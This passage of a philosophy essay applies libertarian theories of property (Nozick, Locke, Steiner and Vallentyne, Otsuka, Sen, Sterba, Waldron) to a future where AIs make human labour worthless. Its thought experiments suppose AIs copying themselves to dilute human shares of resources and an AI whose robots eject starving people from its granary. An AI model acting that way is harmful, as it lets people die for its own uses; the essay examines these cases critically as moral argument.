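*Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* proposes that people who appropriate natural resources pay competitive rent, the price set by supply and demand, and that countries pay into a global fund for the resources they have taken. If several AIs bid for the land in the farming example, they would push the rent up to about 60 bushels, since each could produce nearly that much beyond its upkeep. With two claimants sharing the rent equally, B would get 30 bushels a year without working. If natural resources eventually earn nearly all the world's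 income, as Trammell and Patel expect, an equal share of the rent would be worth far more than most people's wages are now.

Spencer saw a difficulty with dividing the land equally among all adults on a certain day. What would happen to those who came of age the next morning, were born the next year, or had fathers who sold their plots and squandered the money? Steiner and Vallentyne answer that the shares change as new people arrive. If natural resources are worth 90 units and there are 10 people, each may hold 9 units without owing compensation. When 20 more people arrive, the equal share falls to 3, and anyone with more must give up the excess or pay for it.

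Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, proposes a more demanding principle, on which you may acquire unowned resources if and only if you leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. Shares are equally advantageous when they let each person reach the same level of welfare. Someone who needs more resources to reach that level, for instance because of a disability, may therefore claim more.

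Otsuka illustrates this with an island where some people cannot work. They receive all the beachfront, and the able-bodied receive the farmland. The able-bodied pay in food to use the beach. Both groups could live equally well, and nobody is forced to work for anybody else. People in an AI economy might be like the islanders who cannot work. They could own land and energy, and AIs could pay to use them.

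But the AIs would have to want what people owned. Otsuka considers able-bodied islanders who want only their own subsistence and wouldn't grow extra food in exchange for any amount of beachfront. He proposes that in this case, only people properly convicted of crimes should pay taxes to support the disabled. Under that rule, AIs that never broke the law would not have to pay. Healthy humans whose shares included farmland would still be safer than Otsuka's disabled islanders, because they could work the land themselves.

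Critics doubt that this is still libertarianism. A writer in the Mises Review imagines a society in which everyone owns himself, but one man legally owns all property beyond what the others need to scrape by. He would have nearly absolute command over them, and it would make little difference if he were also the only disabled person there. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003) suggests that Otsuka's compromise gives egalitarians almost everything they want and libertarians almost nothing. It also notes that an absolute standard would be easier to follow, because a settler could take a field without working out everyone else's prospects.

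Otsuka compares his principle to a land reform in which the government gives its own land to people who inherited little. Those who inherited more lose none of what they have, and he thinks talented people likewise lose none of their talent if others are allowed to acquire more land. He also wants everyone to own enough that they never have to work for others to meet their needs. This answers the *Mises Review* only if the able-bodied receive much more than bare subsistence, which Otsuka expects in a prosperous society.

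### Enough to live and act

The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack defends a proviso that, according to Steiner and Vallentyne, roughly forbids actions that severely disable another person's "world interactive powers", meaning her ability to use her own body and talents on the things around her. In one of his examples, a group of people form a circle around a woman without touching her. She cannot leave without pushing through them, which would violate their self-ownership. Mack concludes that they are not entitled to stand there, because if they were, she would have to stay put forever.

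AIs would be doing the same thing if they bought all the land around a village, fenced it and let nobody cross. But an AI that undersold a translator would not breach Mack's condition, since she could still translate as well as before. Her powers would be disabled only when she could find no land, tools or buyers to support herself with, and by then it might be hard to tell which AI had disabled them.

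Mack thinks a proviso on how people use things makes a separate one on ownership unnecessary. Steiner and Vallentyne disagree. Suppose I claim the whole world except for a small plot around each other person, and I walk only where nobody else wants to go. My physical use of the land gets in no one's way, but my ownership does, because nobody else may leave their plot without my permission. Mack could reply that keeping people out is itself an action, and that it disables them just as the circle does. His proviso would then limit how owners may keep people out, even if it left their ownership intact.

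A sufficiency proviso requires owners to leave everyone else enough, but not an equal share. Steiner and Vallentyne describe a version based on a "decent share". You may use or take an unowned thing if and only if doing so either gives you no more than a decent lifetime opportunity to use natural resources, or doesn't adversely affect anyone who is left with less than that. "Decent" might mean enough to meet a person's basic needs.

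AIs that took nearly everything would still satisfy this proviso if they left every human a decent share. Steiner and Vallentyne think the proviso is too weak. They argue that if the Earth could support a wonderful life for everyone, one person may not wreck it and leave the others with only a decent life. A defender of the proviso could answer that people who have enough have no complaint merely because someone else has more. That answer depends on knowing how much is enough, and Steiner and Vallentyne note that Richard Arneson doubts anyone can set the level without being arbitrary.

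Mark Friedman, on his blog Natural Rights Libertarian, bases the proviso on a natural right of self-preservation. Like Fourier, he points to the freedoms that private property ended, and he adds that the people made worse off by this were given no choice. He therefore thinks owners must provide a safety net for innocent people in need as a condition of turning unowned things into property. He considers it unnecessary, and ultimately arbitrary, to compare people's welfare with what it would be in an imaginary world.

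The philosopher Jonathan Wolff had objected that such a safety net would leave out people who are poor through their own irresponsibility, and that it would make Nozick's theory depend partly on how wealth is distributed. Friedman accepts both points but replies that the case for forcing anyone to support the irresponsible is much weaker, and that Nozick never said a theory was better simply for ignoring the distribution of wealth. Workers who lost their wages to AIs would be innocent. A man who sold his farm to an AI and gambled away the money might not be, though his children would. But if Friedman allows no comparison with another world, he needs another way to decide how generous the safety net should be.

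### Taking as a service to latecomers

The philosopher David Schmidtz argues that the first owners can benefit those who come later by taking things. Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, quotes his claim that leaving goods in the commons "practically ensures their ruin". If everyone may fish in a lake, each person has a reason to catch what he can before others do, and soon few fish are left, whereas an owner has a reason to let them breed. Schmidtz concludes that the Lockean proviso requires people to take scarce resources out of the commons, most urgently when they are scarcest.

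Makovi objects that this takes time. Today the lake holds a fixed number of fish, so each fish one person takes leaves one fewer for everyone else. Mack told him in conversation that appropriation reduces scarcity. Makovi accepts this only for the long run, and a landless person who needs to eat this week might not live to benefit.

Schmidtz's argument also doesn't settle who should receive the gains. Suppose a lake would yield 50 tonnes of fish a year if anyone could fish there, and 1,000 if an owner limited fishing. That is a good reason for someone to control access, but a village or Spencer's public landlord could do so instead of a private owner. Latecomers benefit from a private owner if he sells them fish and they have something to pay with. An AI that owned the lake might drain it to cool a data centre, or sell the fish only to people with capital. Makovi mentions that Preston Werner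 used the "historical shadow" of Nozick's proviso against Schmidtz. On this objection, even if saving the lake justified taking it, the owner could still breach the proviso later by what he did with it.

The American economist Murray Rothbard rejected every proviso, and warned that Locke's could abolish all private ownership of land. He held that anyone may make unowned land his own, and that owners may refuse to sell or rent to people who arrive too late to find any. He considered arriving too late one of the risks of life in a free society. He also thought that a man surrounded by hostile landowners had no right to cross their land, and should have made friends or bought a right of way beforehand.

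Steiner and Vallentyne call this view radical right-libertarianism and list Jan Narveson as another supporter. They find it implausible because it implies that someone could destroy the world before others have claimed any of it, or take all of it and leave everyone else in misery, without doing any injustice. Rothbard expected latecomers to get most of what they wanted by paying the market price. That expectation is reasonable when latecomers can earn money, but a person whose labour AIs had made worthless could not pay.

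Makovi offers a different argument against a proviso. Property exists to settle who may use things when there are not enough for everyone, but in that situation nobody can take something and leave enough for others. Locke's condition would then forbid property exactly where people needed it to avoid conflict. This is a problem for Locke's wording, but much less of one for conditions that let people take what they like if they compensate others.

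Makovi rejects both Nozick's condition and the left-libertarian ones, partly because he thinks nobody can compare how well off different people are. Otsuka's principle depends on such comparisons, but competitive rent doesn't, because it depends only on what people will bid for the land.

The table applies these principles to the case where A is an AI that has no use for B's work and clears 60 bushels after upkeep. It assumes that B needs 6 bushels to live.

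| Account | Condition on owning land | What B could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rothbard | None | Nothing |
| Schmidtz | Ownership saves what open access would ruin | No fixed amount |
| Friedman | Owners provide a safety net for the innocent | About 6 bushels |
| Decent share | Everyone else has enough | 6 bushels or somewhat more |
| Mack | Owners do not severely disable others' powers | Enough land or work to support himself |
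| Steiner and Vallentyne | Everyone else has a share of equal value | 30 bushels |
| Otsuka | Everyone else can live equally well | More than 30 if B needs more than A to live well |
| Cohen, if the land is jointly owned | Everyone consents | 10 to 50 bushels, by bargaining |
| Spencer | Nobody may own it | Equal use of public land |

### When claimants can be copied

An equal share looks generous to B because there are only two claimants. If A makes one copy of itself and the copy also gets a share, B's share of the 60 bushels falls from 30 to 20. With ten copies there are 12 claimants, and B gets 5 bushels, which is less than he needs to live. The AIs haven't touched B or his property, and each has claimed only the share it is owed under the principle.

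AIs would have this claim only if they had rights. Steiner and Vallentyne write that libertarians have traditionally based rights on the capacity to make choices, which would exclude young children. On that view, an AI that could plan its own life might be entitled to a share of the Earth even though a human baby would not be. If rights protect interests instead, an AI would need interests of its own, and Steiner and Vallentyne think only beings that can have experiences have the relevant kind.

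Suppose AIs do count, and natural resources bring in rent of $800 trillion a year. Divided equally among 8 billion humans, that is $100,000 each. The table's second column shows how this share falls as the AI population repeatedly doubles from 8 billion. The third column shows what each human would get if shares had to provide equal welfare, as Otsuka proposes, and an AI needed only a thousandth as much as a human to live equally well.

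| Number of AIs | Equal rent for every claimant | Rent per human if welfare is equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 8 billion | $50,000 | $99,900 |
| 256 billion (5 doublings) | $3,030 | $96,900 |
| 8.2 trillion (10 doublings) | $98 | $49,400 |
| 8,400 trillion (20 doublings) | $0.10 | $95 |

If AIs doubled their numbers every month, an equal share of rent would fall below $100 in ten months. Otsuka's principle would delay this by another ten months, as long as AIs could live well on so little. If an AI needed more than a human to live equally well, people would do worse under his principle than under an equal division of rent. Someone would also have to find out how well an AI was living, and the worry raised on Crooked Timber about applying the standard is even more serious for AIs than for humans.

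The table holds the total rent fixed, although more AIs would probably produce more and bid more for land. In Korinek's example with one good, once AIs did nearly all the work, quadrupling their number would about double the rent, so the rent per claimant would still fall by about half.

Steiner and Vallentyne defend a rule for human parents that could also limit copying. In their example, two people have equal claims to 60 units of natural resources, so each gets 30. One of them deliberately creates a third person, who also has an equal claim to 30. They argue that the creator must provide those 30 units from his own share, which leaves him with nothing, while the other original person keeps his 30. If the same rule applied to the farmers, A could copy itself once without taking anything from B.

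The rule fails if A makes ten copies, because they would be entitled to 300 bushels and A has only 30. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that other people must provide the shares if a creator can't, because the new person has done nothing to lose his claim. B would then have to help provide for A's copies after all. To protect B, somebody would have to stop A from making a copy until A had set aside a full share for it. A could provide that share from wealth it had earned, since factories and other artefacts can make up for natural resources.

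Some libertarians would call such a restriction aggression, since A would be running its own program on its own computers. A left-libertarian could reply that A was using up B's share of the Earth. The same rule would apply to people who build AIs. If each share were worth $100,000 a year, a company that created a million AIs with rights would owe them $100 billion a year, even before they made any copies of themselves.

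It would also be hard on human parents. A couple with two children would have to hand over both their shares, and in an economy without wages they might have little else to live on. But Steiner and Vallentyne think that whatever a person still owns at death returns to the common pool, so newborns could receive the shares of people who had died instead. A stable human population would then need no extra resources. AIs that never died would never return their shares, which would be a reason, beyond simply favouring humans, to treat copying differently from having children.

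An AI might run a copy for an hour and then delete it. Steiner and Vallentyne are inclined to give each person equally valuable opportunities over a whole life, however long the life is. The copy would then be entitled to as much as someone who lived for 80 years. If shares were proportional to time lived, the copy would be entitled to about 1/700,000 as much as that person, but an AI that ran for 8,000 years could claim 100 times as much as the person.

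A decent share would protect people for longer than an equal one. If a human needed $10,000 a year and an AI $20, the $800 trillion could support every human and 36 trillion AIs. With more AIs than that, there would not be enough for everyone, and the proviso would need a further rule about who came first.

Nozick's guarantee is much smaller, but it would not shrink in this way if the comparison were with a world without property, in which the AIs would not exist. B could still demand the 10 bushels he used to grow, however many copies A made. An equal share of 60 bushels would give him more than that only if there were fewer than six claimants.

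## Whether people can starve with no right violated

In the farming example, B had a claim to grain because A had taken a field that B used to farm, or one to which they had an equal claim. Suppose instead that A has paid everything it owed for the land, or that Rothbard was right and it never owed anything. B is still hungry, and A has a barn full of wheat. Most people would say that B has a right to life, but this may only be a right not to be killed. If so, A can keep the wheat and B can starve without anyone violating his rights.

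### Hunger beside full shops

People have often starved near food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the Indian economist Amartya Sen challenged the common belief that famines are caused by too little food, and asked who could get the food that existed. People can use what they have, such as their labour, land or savings, to grow food or buy it. Vijay Joshi explains in a London Review of Books review that what they can get also depends on whether they find work, what it pays, what food costs, and their taxes and benefits. Sen called the range of goods a person could legally obtain in these ways their exchange entitlement. Unlike Nozick's entitlement theory, Sen's concept describes what the law lets people have and does not imply that the law is just.

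A family that buys all its food and has a daily income of M can buy M/P kilograms of rice a day when rice costs P per kilogram. Suppose it needs 2 kg a day, earns $4 and pays $1 per kilogram, so it can buy 4 kg. If the price rises to $4, it can afford only 1 kg. The same happens if the price stays at $1 but AIs undersell the family's labour and its income drops to $1. In both cases, the family goes short even if the shops hold as much rice as before.

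Sen's best-known example is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, which killed two to three million people. He estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average for the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. A labourer whose pay stayed the same could buy little more than a third as much rice.

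Most people in Bengal suffered little or no hardship. Wartime spending had raised many incomes in Calcutta, and the government and large employers supplied cheap food there. Farm labourers, fishermen and village craftsmen died in large numbers because what they sold no longer bought enough rice. Sharecroppers, who received part of the crop, fared better than labourers who worked for cash.

Sen wrote that people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected. The shopkeepers had not robbed the people who died, and the law gave those people no claim to the food. He concluded that starvation can reflect "legality with a vengeance". He also suggested, in a passage quoted by ODI, a British development research institute, that most famines happen because the law does not entitle people to enough food, not because somebody deprives them of what is legally theirs.

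Later researchers disputed his figures. *Sen (1981): Poverty and Famines*, a summary of the book and its critics, reports that Bowbrick and others thought the food supply in Bengal had fallen by more than Sen allowed. The historian Mark Tauger argued in 2003 that a fungal disease had damaged the 1942 rice crop far more than official estimates showed. If they are right, Bengal is poor evidence that people starve when food is plentiful. But a shortage would still not explain who starved. If a 20 per cent shortage had been shared equally, many people would have gone hungry, but the deaths would not have fallen so heavily on people without land. Sen also studied other famines and found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in any other year between 1971 and 1976.

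Libertarians have a better objection to the Bengal example. The colonial government seized or destroyed boats and removed rice from coastal districts in case Japan invaded. It paid for the war partly by creating money, and provincial governments restricted trade in grain. A fisherman who starved after officials took his boat was a victim of aggression in Nozick's sense. These policies probably made the famine much worse, so Bengal does not show that peaceful trade alone killed millions.

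However, the same thing could happen without any of these wrongs. A boom in one part of an economy can raise food prices for people who did not share in it. AIs could cause such a rise by bidding for farmland, and could drive down wages at the same time.

Sen took up the moral question in *Property and Hunger* (1988). If people value property rights for their results, a famine counts against the rules that led to it. Those who value the rights for their own sake can still care about other things, including whether people have enough to eat. According to Manchester University's lecture slides, *Amartya Sen “Property and Hunger”*, Sen attributes famine to a mistake in how people value rights, rather than to overpopulation or a failure to grow more food. Nozick would reply that property rights are side-constraints, which nobody may weigh against hunger.

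### What a right to life is a right to

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand argued that people must have property rights because they need material things to live. Nozick answers in a note that "a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live", since other people may have rights over those things. He thinks it is at most a right to have or strive for what one needs, as long as this violates nobody else's rights.

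We therefore have to know who owns the wheat before we can tell whether B's right to life lets him eat it. B cannot prove that the wheat is his by saying that he will die without it. To show that it belongs to A, A's supporters need a theory of how people come to own things and what ownership includes. Nozick says that this theory must come before any appeal to a right to life.

Nozick also imagines ten Robinson Crusoes who have each worked alone on a separate island and then learn that they can send goods to one another. One of them has much less than the others and may be starving, perhaps because his island is the poorest. Nozick thinks he has no claim of justice to what the others have made. They would be failing to help him, but they have taken nothing from him and do not stop him from using what is on his own island. A person without land in an AI economy is in a different position,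 because he would have to use somebody else's land to try to feed himself.

Nozick leaves open whether property rights would hold whatever happened. In another note, he says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate side-constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". If they may, a famine that killed a billion people would surely qualify. But he gives no threshold, and any threshold would treat some victims oddly. If preventing a million deaths justified breaking into a granary but preventing a thousand did not, whether a starving man could justifiably break in would depend on how many others were starving.

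This possible exception differs from the proviso, under which the owner of an island never had a right to order a castaway to leave. If a catastrophe overrides an owner's right, he still has it, and Nozick says the overridden right leaves some trace. The trace might be a debt, so hungry people who took $100,000 worth of grain in an emergency might have to repay its owner once they could. They would owe nothing if he had never been entitled to withhold the grain.

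In *Nozick, Libertarianism, and Rights*, Hodson tries to show that the rights Nozick defends justify feeding people. Suppose Jones is about to butcher Smith, sincerely believing him to be a dead animal. Smith may stop him even though Jones means no harm. Hodson argues that, in the same way, many innocent purchases can together leave someone without the means to stay alive, and that the state may then protect him even if no single purchase was unjust.

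The two cases are less alike than the argument requires. Jones's knife would cut Smith's body, which Smith owns. The purchases would leave his body untouched and take bread off the market, but nobody had promised him that bread. The purchases violate his right to life only if that right includes access to food, which Nozick denies.

Hodson also considers an infant whose arms and legs stop growing because Jones gives him a drug. The infant can still do everything he could do before, but Jones has clearly violated his rights. Hodson infers that rights protect children's chance to grow up healthy, and that the state may correct the distribution of property when it leaves too little to raise them. He is right that a person can be wronged without losing anything he already had. But the drug acts on the child's body, so the example does not settle whether other people must leave the child enough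 to eat.

### Working or starving

Nozick claims that a worker may accept a job voluntarily even if he would otherwise starve. He bases this on an example in which twenty-six women and twenty-six men want to marry, and each sex agrees on how to rank the other. The two at the top choose each other, then the next two, until only Z and Z′ are left. Each would have preferred any of the other 25, but they can now only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says they marry voluntarily, because the others had a right to make the choices that narrowed their options. He applies the same reasoning to the worker.

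On this view, natural limits do not make a choice involuntary. Somebody who must work to survive on a desert island works voluntarily, even though he has no decent alternative. Other people make a choice involuntary only if they limit it in ways they have no right to.

The NYU lecture notes *Robert Nozick “Equality, Envy, Exploitation, etc.”* raise two problems for this definition. It implies that a criminal whom the state has rightfully imprisoned is not forced to stay in his cell, and that miners trapped by a cave-in are not forced to stay underground. Nozick could reply that the miners make no choice, since they cannot leave, whereas Z can turn down the job. This reply is harder to make about a prisoner who could try to escape and is deterred only by the guards. We would normally say that the guards force him to stay and are entitled to do so.

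In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), the philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues against making voluntariness depend on rights. By her definition, which Bornschein quotes, a choice is involuntary if and only if the person makes it because the alternatives they believe they have are unacceptable. Z would take the job involuntarily if he took it to avoid starving, even if everyone else had done nothing wrong. But if he loved the work and would have chosen it anyway, his choice would be voluntary.

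This doesn't mean the law should cancel Z's contract. AIER's *What limits should be placed on the ability of individuals to enter into negotiable agreements?* compares a woman who holds a gun to a man's head with one who has water in a desert and meets a man dying of thirst. If the thirsty man could not make a binding promise to pay, the woman might keep the water, and he would be worse off. The woman with the gun created the danger, so refusing to enforce her contracts gives her less reason to threaten anyone. A desperate person may need to make a bad bargain, though it can still be unjust that he has no better option.

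We cannot use Nozick's definition of voluntary choice to decide whether Z's situation is unjust, because the definition already depends on whether the people who own the food are entitled to keep it from him. If they are not, their refusal helps force him to take the job. His agreement to work for them therefore cannot show that their property is legitimate.

If AIs have no use for Z's work, there may be no job for him to accept. In that case, the only question is whether the AIs may keep the food from him, since he hasn't agreed to anything, voluntarily or not.

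### Locke on another man's plenty

Nozick took his proviso from Locke's *Second Treatise*. In section 42 of the *First Treatise*, Locke gave the hungry a more direct claim. He was answering Robert Filmer, who had argued that God gave Adam the whole world and that kings inherited Adam's authority. Locke replied that even if Adam had owned everything, he could not have used hunger to make other people obey him, because God had given a person in need a right to the surplus of other people's goods.

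Locke writes that charity gives a man "a title to so much out of another's plenty" as will keep him from extreme want when he has no other means to survive. He argues that an owner who withholds this relief to make a starving man his servant is no better than someone who holds a dagger to a weaker man's throat and offers him death or slavery.

In *Venditio*, a manuscript from 1695, Locke applied similar ideas to trade. A merchant sells wheat for 20 shillings a bushel in Dunkirk, where people are close to famine, and for 5 shillings in nearby Ostend. Locke sees nothing wrong with this, since 20 shillings is the market price in Dunkirk. But he thinks it would be wrong for the merchant to sail away because the townspeople cannot pay even more, or to charge so much that they have nothing left to live on. If any of them die because of his extortion, Locke considers him guilty of murder. He also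 thinks the merchant must accept some loss to keep people from dying.

Locke's principle would protect people in cases that Nozick's proviso does not cover. If AIs invented a life-saving drug and made it from common chemicals, they would not breach the proviso by refusing to sell it. But under Locke's principle, a dying patient could claim a dose if the AIs had plenty and he had no other way to survive, whether or not he would have been better off in a world without property.

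Locke writes of charity as a right and a title, and says that an owner cannot justly refuse it. Many people instead think of charity as a duty that nobody may enforce, like a duty to be grateful. If Locke means this literally, a starving person who takes bread from a full pantry is not stealing, because the owner's title never covered bread that he could spare and the other person needed to live. But his argument relies on what God gave to whom, so a libertarian who wants to leave religion out of it needs another reason to think that property has this limit.

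### Sterba's argument from liberty

The American philosopher James Sterba tried to provide one without giving up the libertarian idea of liberty. His argument, which he defended in *From Liberty to Welfare* (1994) and other works, runs roughly as follows.

1. A person has liberty to the extent that other people do not stop him from doing what he wants or is able to do.
2. If a rich person stops a poor one from taking surplus food, he limits the poor person's liberty.
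3. If the poor person takes the food, he limits the rich person's liberty to use it for luxuries.
4. The law cannot protect both liberties, so it has to choose between them.
5. Morality cannot require a sacrifice that it would be unreasonable to ask of someone.
6. It is unreasonable to ask the poor to starve so that the rich can have luxuries, but reasonable to ask the rich to give up luxuries so that the poor can live.

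Therefore people who cannot meet their basic needs any other way have a right to take what they need from the surplus of the rich.

A right to take food from the rich would be a negative right, of the kind libertarians already accept. The rich would not have to bring anybody food, but they would have to let people take it. Sterba thinks this right would lead to a welfare state. The rich would probably rather pay a tax than have strangers come into their homes for food. But a right to take food is of little use to someone too ill to go and get it. Without a welfare system, that person would still depend on somebody else to bring the food.

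Someone could reject the conclusion by denying that the owner limits anyone's liberty. On this view, the poor person was never at liberty to take the food because it was not his. Someone could also accept that the two liberties conflict but deny that we should choose between them by comparing how much each person would sacrifice. Nozick might object that Sterba trades one life against another, as utilitarians do. But Sterba asks what each person could reasonably accept instead of adding up gains and losses, so small gains in happiness for a million rich people could not outweigh one person's starvation.

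Narveson replies that the two people are in different positions, because someone who grows wheat on unused land interferes with no one, while someone who later takes it disrupts what the grower was already doing. He therefore thinks liberty favours whoever was there first. In *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), he bases rights on an agreement that each person has a self-interested reason to accept. Nearly everyone gains if nobody attacks or robs anybody else, but the rich would gain nothing by also letting the poor take their surplus.

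Sterba can answer that a person who will starve if he keeps the agreement has no reason to accept it either. In a normal economy, a poor man might accept it because security helps employers and traders, who may then offer him work. If AIs have made his work worthless, he would give up his last way to get food in return for a promise that nobody will attack him. The AIs might have little reason to make even that promise if he could neither help nor hurt them, so Narveson's approach may give him weaker rights than Nozick's.

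Tibor Machan, another libertarian philosopher, objected that Sterba was basing a general right on unusual cases. In *Individuals and Their Rights* (1989), he argued that people normally have the opportunity to meet their own basic needs, and that when they don't, the cause is often political oppression. In those cases, the right response would be to end the oppression. Machan allowed that someone might be truly helpless, but he didn't think such rare emergencies should determine property law.

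Machan's claim that people need someone else's surplus only in emergencies is empirical. Poverty was already common enough in 1989 to make it doubtful, and AIs could make it clearly false. If full automation pushed the wages of a billion people without property below the price of food, needing someone else's surplus would become the ordinary condition of anyone who owned nothing. Machan could not blame oppression either, because nobody would have oppressed them.

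### Having nowhere to go

In *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom* (1991), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends the idea that owners limit other people's liberty. He starts from the fact that every human action has to happen somewhere, so a person who may not be in a place is not free to sleep, eat or wash there. Property rules determine who may be where, and if someone stays after the owner tells him to leave, the police may drag him away.

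Most people have at least one private place they can go without asking. A homeless person has none, so his freedom depends on streets, parks and other public land. Rothbard wanted all land, including streets, to be private. Waldron points out that a homeless person might then have nowhere he was allowed to be, a possibility that had also worried Spencer. He would not be free to do anything without some owner's permission.

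Waldron says that poor people nearly always lack freedom itself, not only the means to use it. Homeless people can usually climb a wall or open a door, but they stay out because somebody would remove or punish them if they went in. Defenders of free markets usually define liberty as freedom from exactly that kind of interference.

Others say that you do not limit a person's freedom by stopping him from doing wrong, and that trespass is wrong. Waldron replies that this makes property part of the definition of freedom. Defenders of private property could then no longer argue that it is good because it makes people free, since any society that enforced its property rules would count as free, whatever the rules were. Waldron argues that property rules limit freedom and so need good reasons. He does not conclude that all property is unjust, since a law can limit freedom for good reasons, as laws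 against assault do.

Waldron also considers the objection that nobody intended to leave the homeless person without a place to go, since each owner wants him to go somewhere else. He accepts that there may be no one to blame for the overall result, but replies that every eviction is still deliberate and that each owner has a good idea of what the others will do. He cites Derek Parfit's advice to ask whether your act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. So the thousand AIs that bought up the farmland could not excuse their evictions by saying that each had cleared only one field.

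The legal opportunity to rent or buy a home one day is also not enough for homeless people. They need somewhere to sleep and wash in the meantime, and finding a job is harder without an address or clean clothes. Waldron was writing about an economy in which a job might eventually get them off the street. If AIs did all the work, even the opportunity to rent or buy a home later would be close to worthless.

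Waldron's argument is about freedom, but it also helps clarify the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Libertarians rely on this difference when they say that a person who does not feed the hungry has not killed them. Suppose a stranger shelters in a farmer's barn during a blizzard, and the farmer carries him outside, where he freezes to death. The cold killed him, but the farmer did much more than fail to help, because the stranger would have lived if the farmer had done nothing.

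The farmer might reply that he built the barn. If he had never existed, the stranger would have had no shelter and would have frozen anyway, so the farmer only took back something he had provided. Nozick similarly argues that someone who lends his bus to a group for a year may take it back even though they have come to depend on it. The reply would not work if the stranger had been sheltering in a cave, because the farmer did not make it.

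The table applies both comparisons to several cases.

| What the owner does | If the owner did nothing today | If the owner had never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Does not send food to a distant famine | The person dies | The person dies |
| Removes someone from a barn the owner built | He lives | He dies |
| Removes someone from a cave | He lives | He lives |
| Guards wheat grown on land nobody else could have farmed | He lives | He dies |
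| Guards wheat grown on land the hungry person could have farmed | He lives | He lives |

The first case is the only one in which the owner merely allows a death on both comparisons. He does harm on both when he removes someone from a cave, or guards wheat grown on land that person could have farmed. In the other two cases, whether he does harm or merely allows it depends on which comparison we use, and that choice is partly a choice about property. If we imagine the owner gone, we treat everything he made as a benefit he may withdraw, but if we imagine him doing nothing today, we treat the barn and the wheat as part of the world everyone now lives in.

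Doing harm is not always wrong. A woman who pushes a burglar out of her house in winter has done something to him, but most people would think she was allowed to, at least if he had somewhere else to go. An owner who evicts a homeless man may also have a right to do it, but the owner cannot defend the eviction by saying that he left the man alone.

Jeremy Waldron thinks that owners have no right to exclude people from their property unless those people can survive. According to *Jeremy Waldron and the Basic Income Debate* (2024), he examined the two main arguments for private property in *The Right to Private Property* (1988) and found that neither justifies a society in which some people own a great deal and many own almost nothing. On this view, any system that excludes people from property owes them at least subsistence.

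### An AI with a full granary

Suppose an AI owns a granary holding 1,000 tonnes of wheat, which it bought honestly and plans to make into plastics. Two thousand people live nearby. They have no land or money, and nobody will hire them. If each needs 250 kg of wheat a year, half the wheat in the granary would feed them all for a year. The AI ignores their requests for food. When some of them walk in and fill their bags, its robots take the wheat back and carry them outside without injuring anyone. By the end of the winter they have all starved.

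In Nozick's theory, the people with the bags are thieves, and the robots are defending the AI's property. The proviso might change this if the wheat grew on land that could have fed the same people. But if it grew in a desert that only the AI knew how to farm, the people would probably have no claim to it, and the AI would have violated no side-constraint.

Under Locke's principle, the people had a title to the 500 tonnes once they had no other way to live and the AI had more than it needed. The AI was therefore the thief when the robots took food from them. Sterba would also condemn the AI, but he would require it only to keep the robots away from the door, not to deliver the wheat.

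Locke and Sterba both need a way to tell what counts as surplus. A human with a thousand tonnes of wheat clearly has more than he needs, because he can eat only so much. An AI might burn the wheat to generate the electricity it runs on, or to power new copies of itself. If every copy's electricity counted as a basic need, the AI could avoid having a surplus by making more copies. Sterba could reply that an AI may not create new needs to escape the claims of people who already exist. He would then have to decide what to do about copies already running, since shutting them down to feed people might sacrifice some lives for others.

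A right to take surplus could also leave less food for next year. If the AI expected to lose half its wheat, it might buy less or store it somewhere else. This is a reason to prefer a predictable tax, or to pay the AI back when possible, but not a reason to let people starve this winter. The danger is smaller than with a human farmer who grew the food himself and might stop. If the AI gave up farming and left the land, people could grow their own food there, unless only the AI could farm it.

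The disagreement about the granary comes down to a few steps.

| Claim | Does it depend on how we define property? |
|---|---|
| People can starve beside a full granary although everyone obeys the law | No, because the law may give them no claim to the food |
| The AI uses force against people when its robots carry them out | No, because the robots move them against their will |
| The people would have lived if the robots had let them keep the wheat | No |
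| The AI commits no aggression by failing to deliver food | Only if some of the food already belongs to the hungry |
| The robots are defending property and not attacking people | Yes |
| The people starve without anyone violating their rights | Yes |

Nobody can therefore tell whether the AI has committed aggression just by watching the robots, because they would move in the same way whether they were stopping a theft or committing one. An engineer who programmed the AI to use force only in defence of its property would still have to tell it whether the wheat was its property when the people at the door were starving.

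## Ways to give everyone capital, and which a libertarian could accept

The people outside the granary starved because they had nothing to exchange for wheat. If each had owned a field, or shares in the company that ran the granary, they could have bought food, and nobody would have needed to decide who was entitled to the surplus. Economists, politicians and AI companies have proposed many ways to give people such property, or an income from it, before their wages fail. A libertarian would judge these plans mainly by where the property comes from.

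### Who would control the assets

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces their income. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. Private owners keep the capital, and citizens influence it only by electing politicians who can tax and regulate companies. With universal basic services, the government provides things such as food and housing for free instead of paying cash.

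A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. It may pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska's does, or help pay for public services, as Norway's does. Under universal basic capital, each person receives their own assets, such as shares in an index fund.

| Proposal | Who owns the capital | What a citizen could do if her income stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income or services | Private owners | Vote for another government |
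| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Vote for a government that will use the state's shares differently |
| Basic capital | Each citizen | Sell her shares, or vote them against the managers |
| Basic capital with off switches | Each citizen | Shut down her own machines |

Trammell and Ho include the off switches to show how far direct control could go. The switches would let people without jobs shut down machines, much as workers can strike. At the other extreme, rich robot owners might give money away every year because each would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

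Shareholders also keep receiving dividends if a company moves to another country, whereas an income funded by taxes could lose its tax base. This could happen quickly in a fast-growing economy. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. If she makes all her new investments in the other country and earns 5 per cent a year, it takes around a decade before she has twice as much capital there as in the one that raised its tax. If she earns 100 per cent, it takes less than a year.

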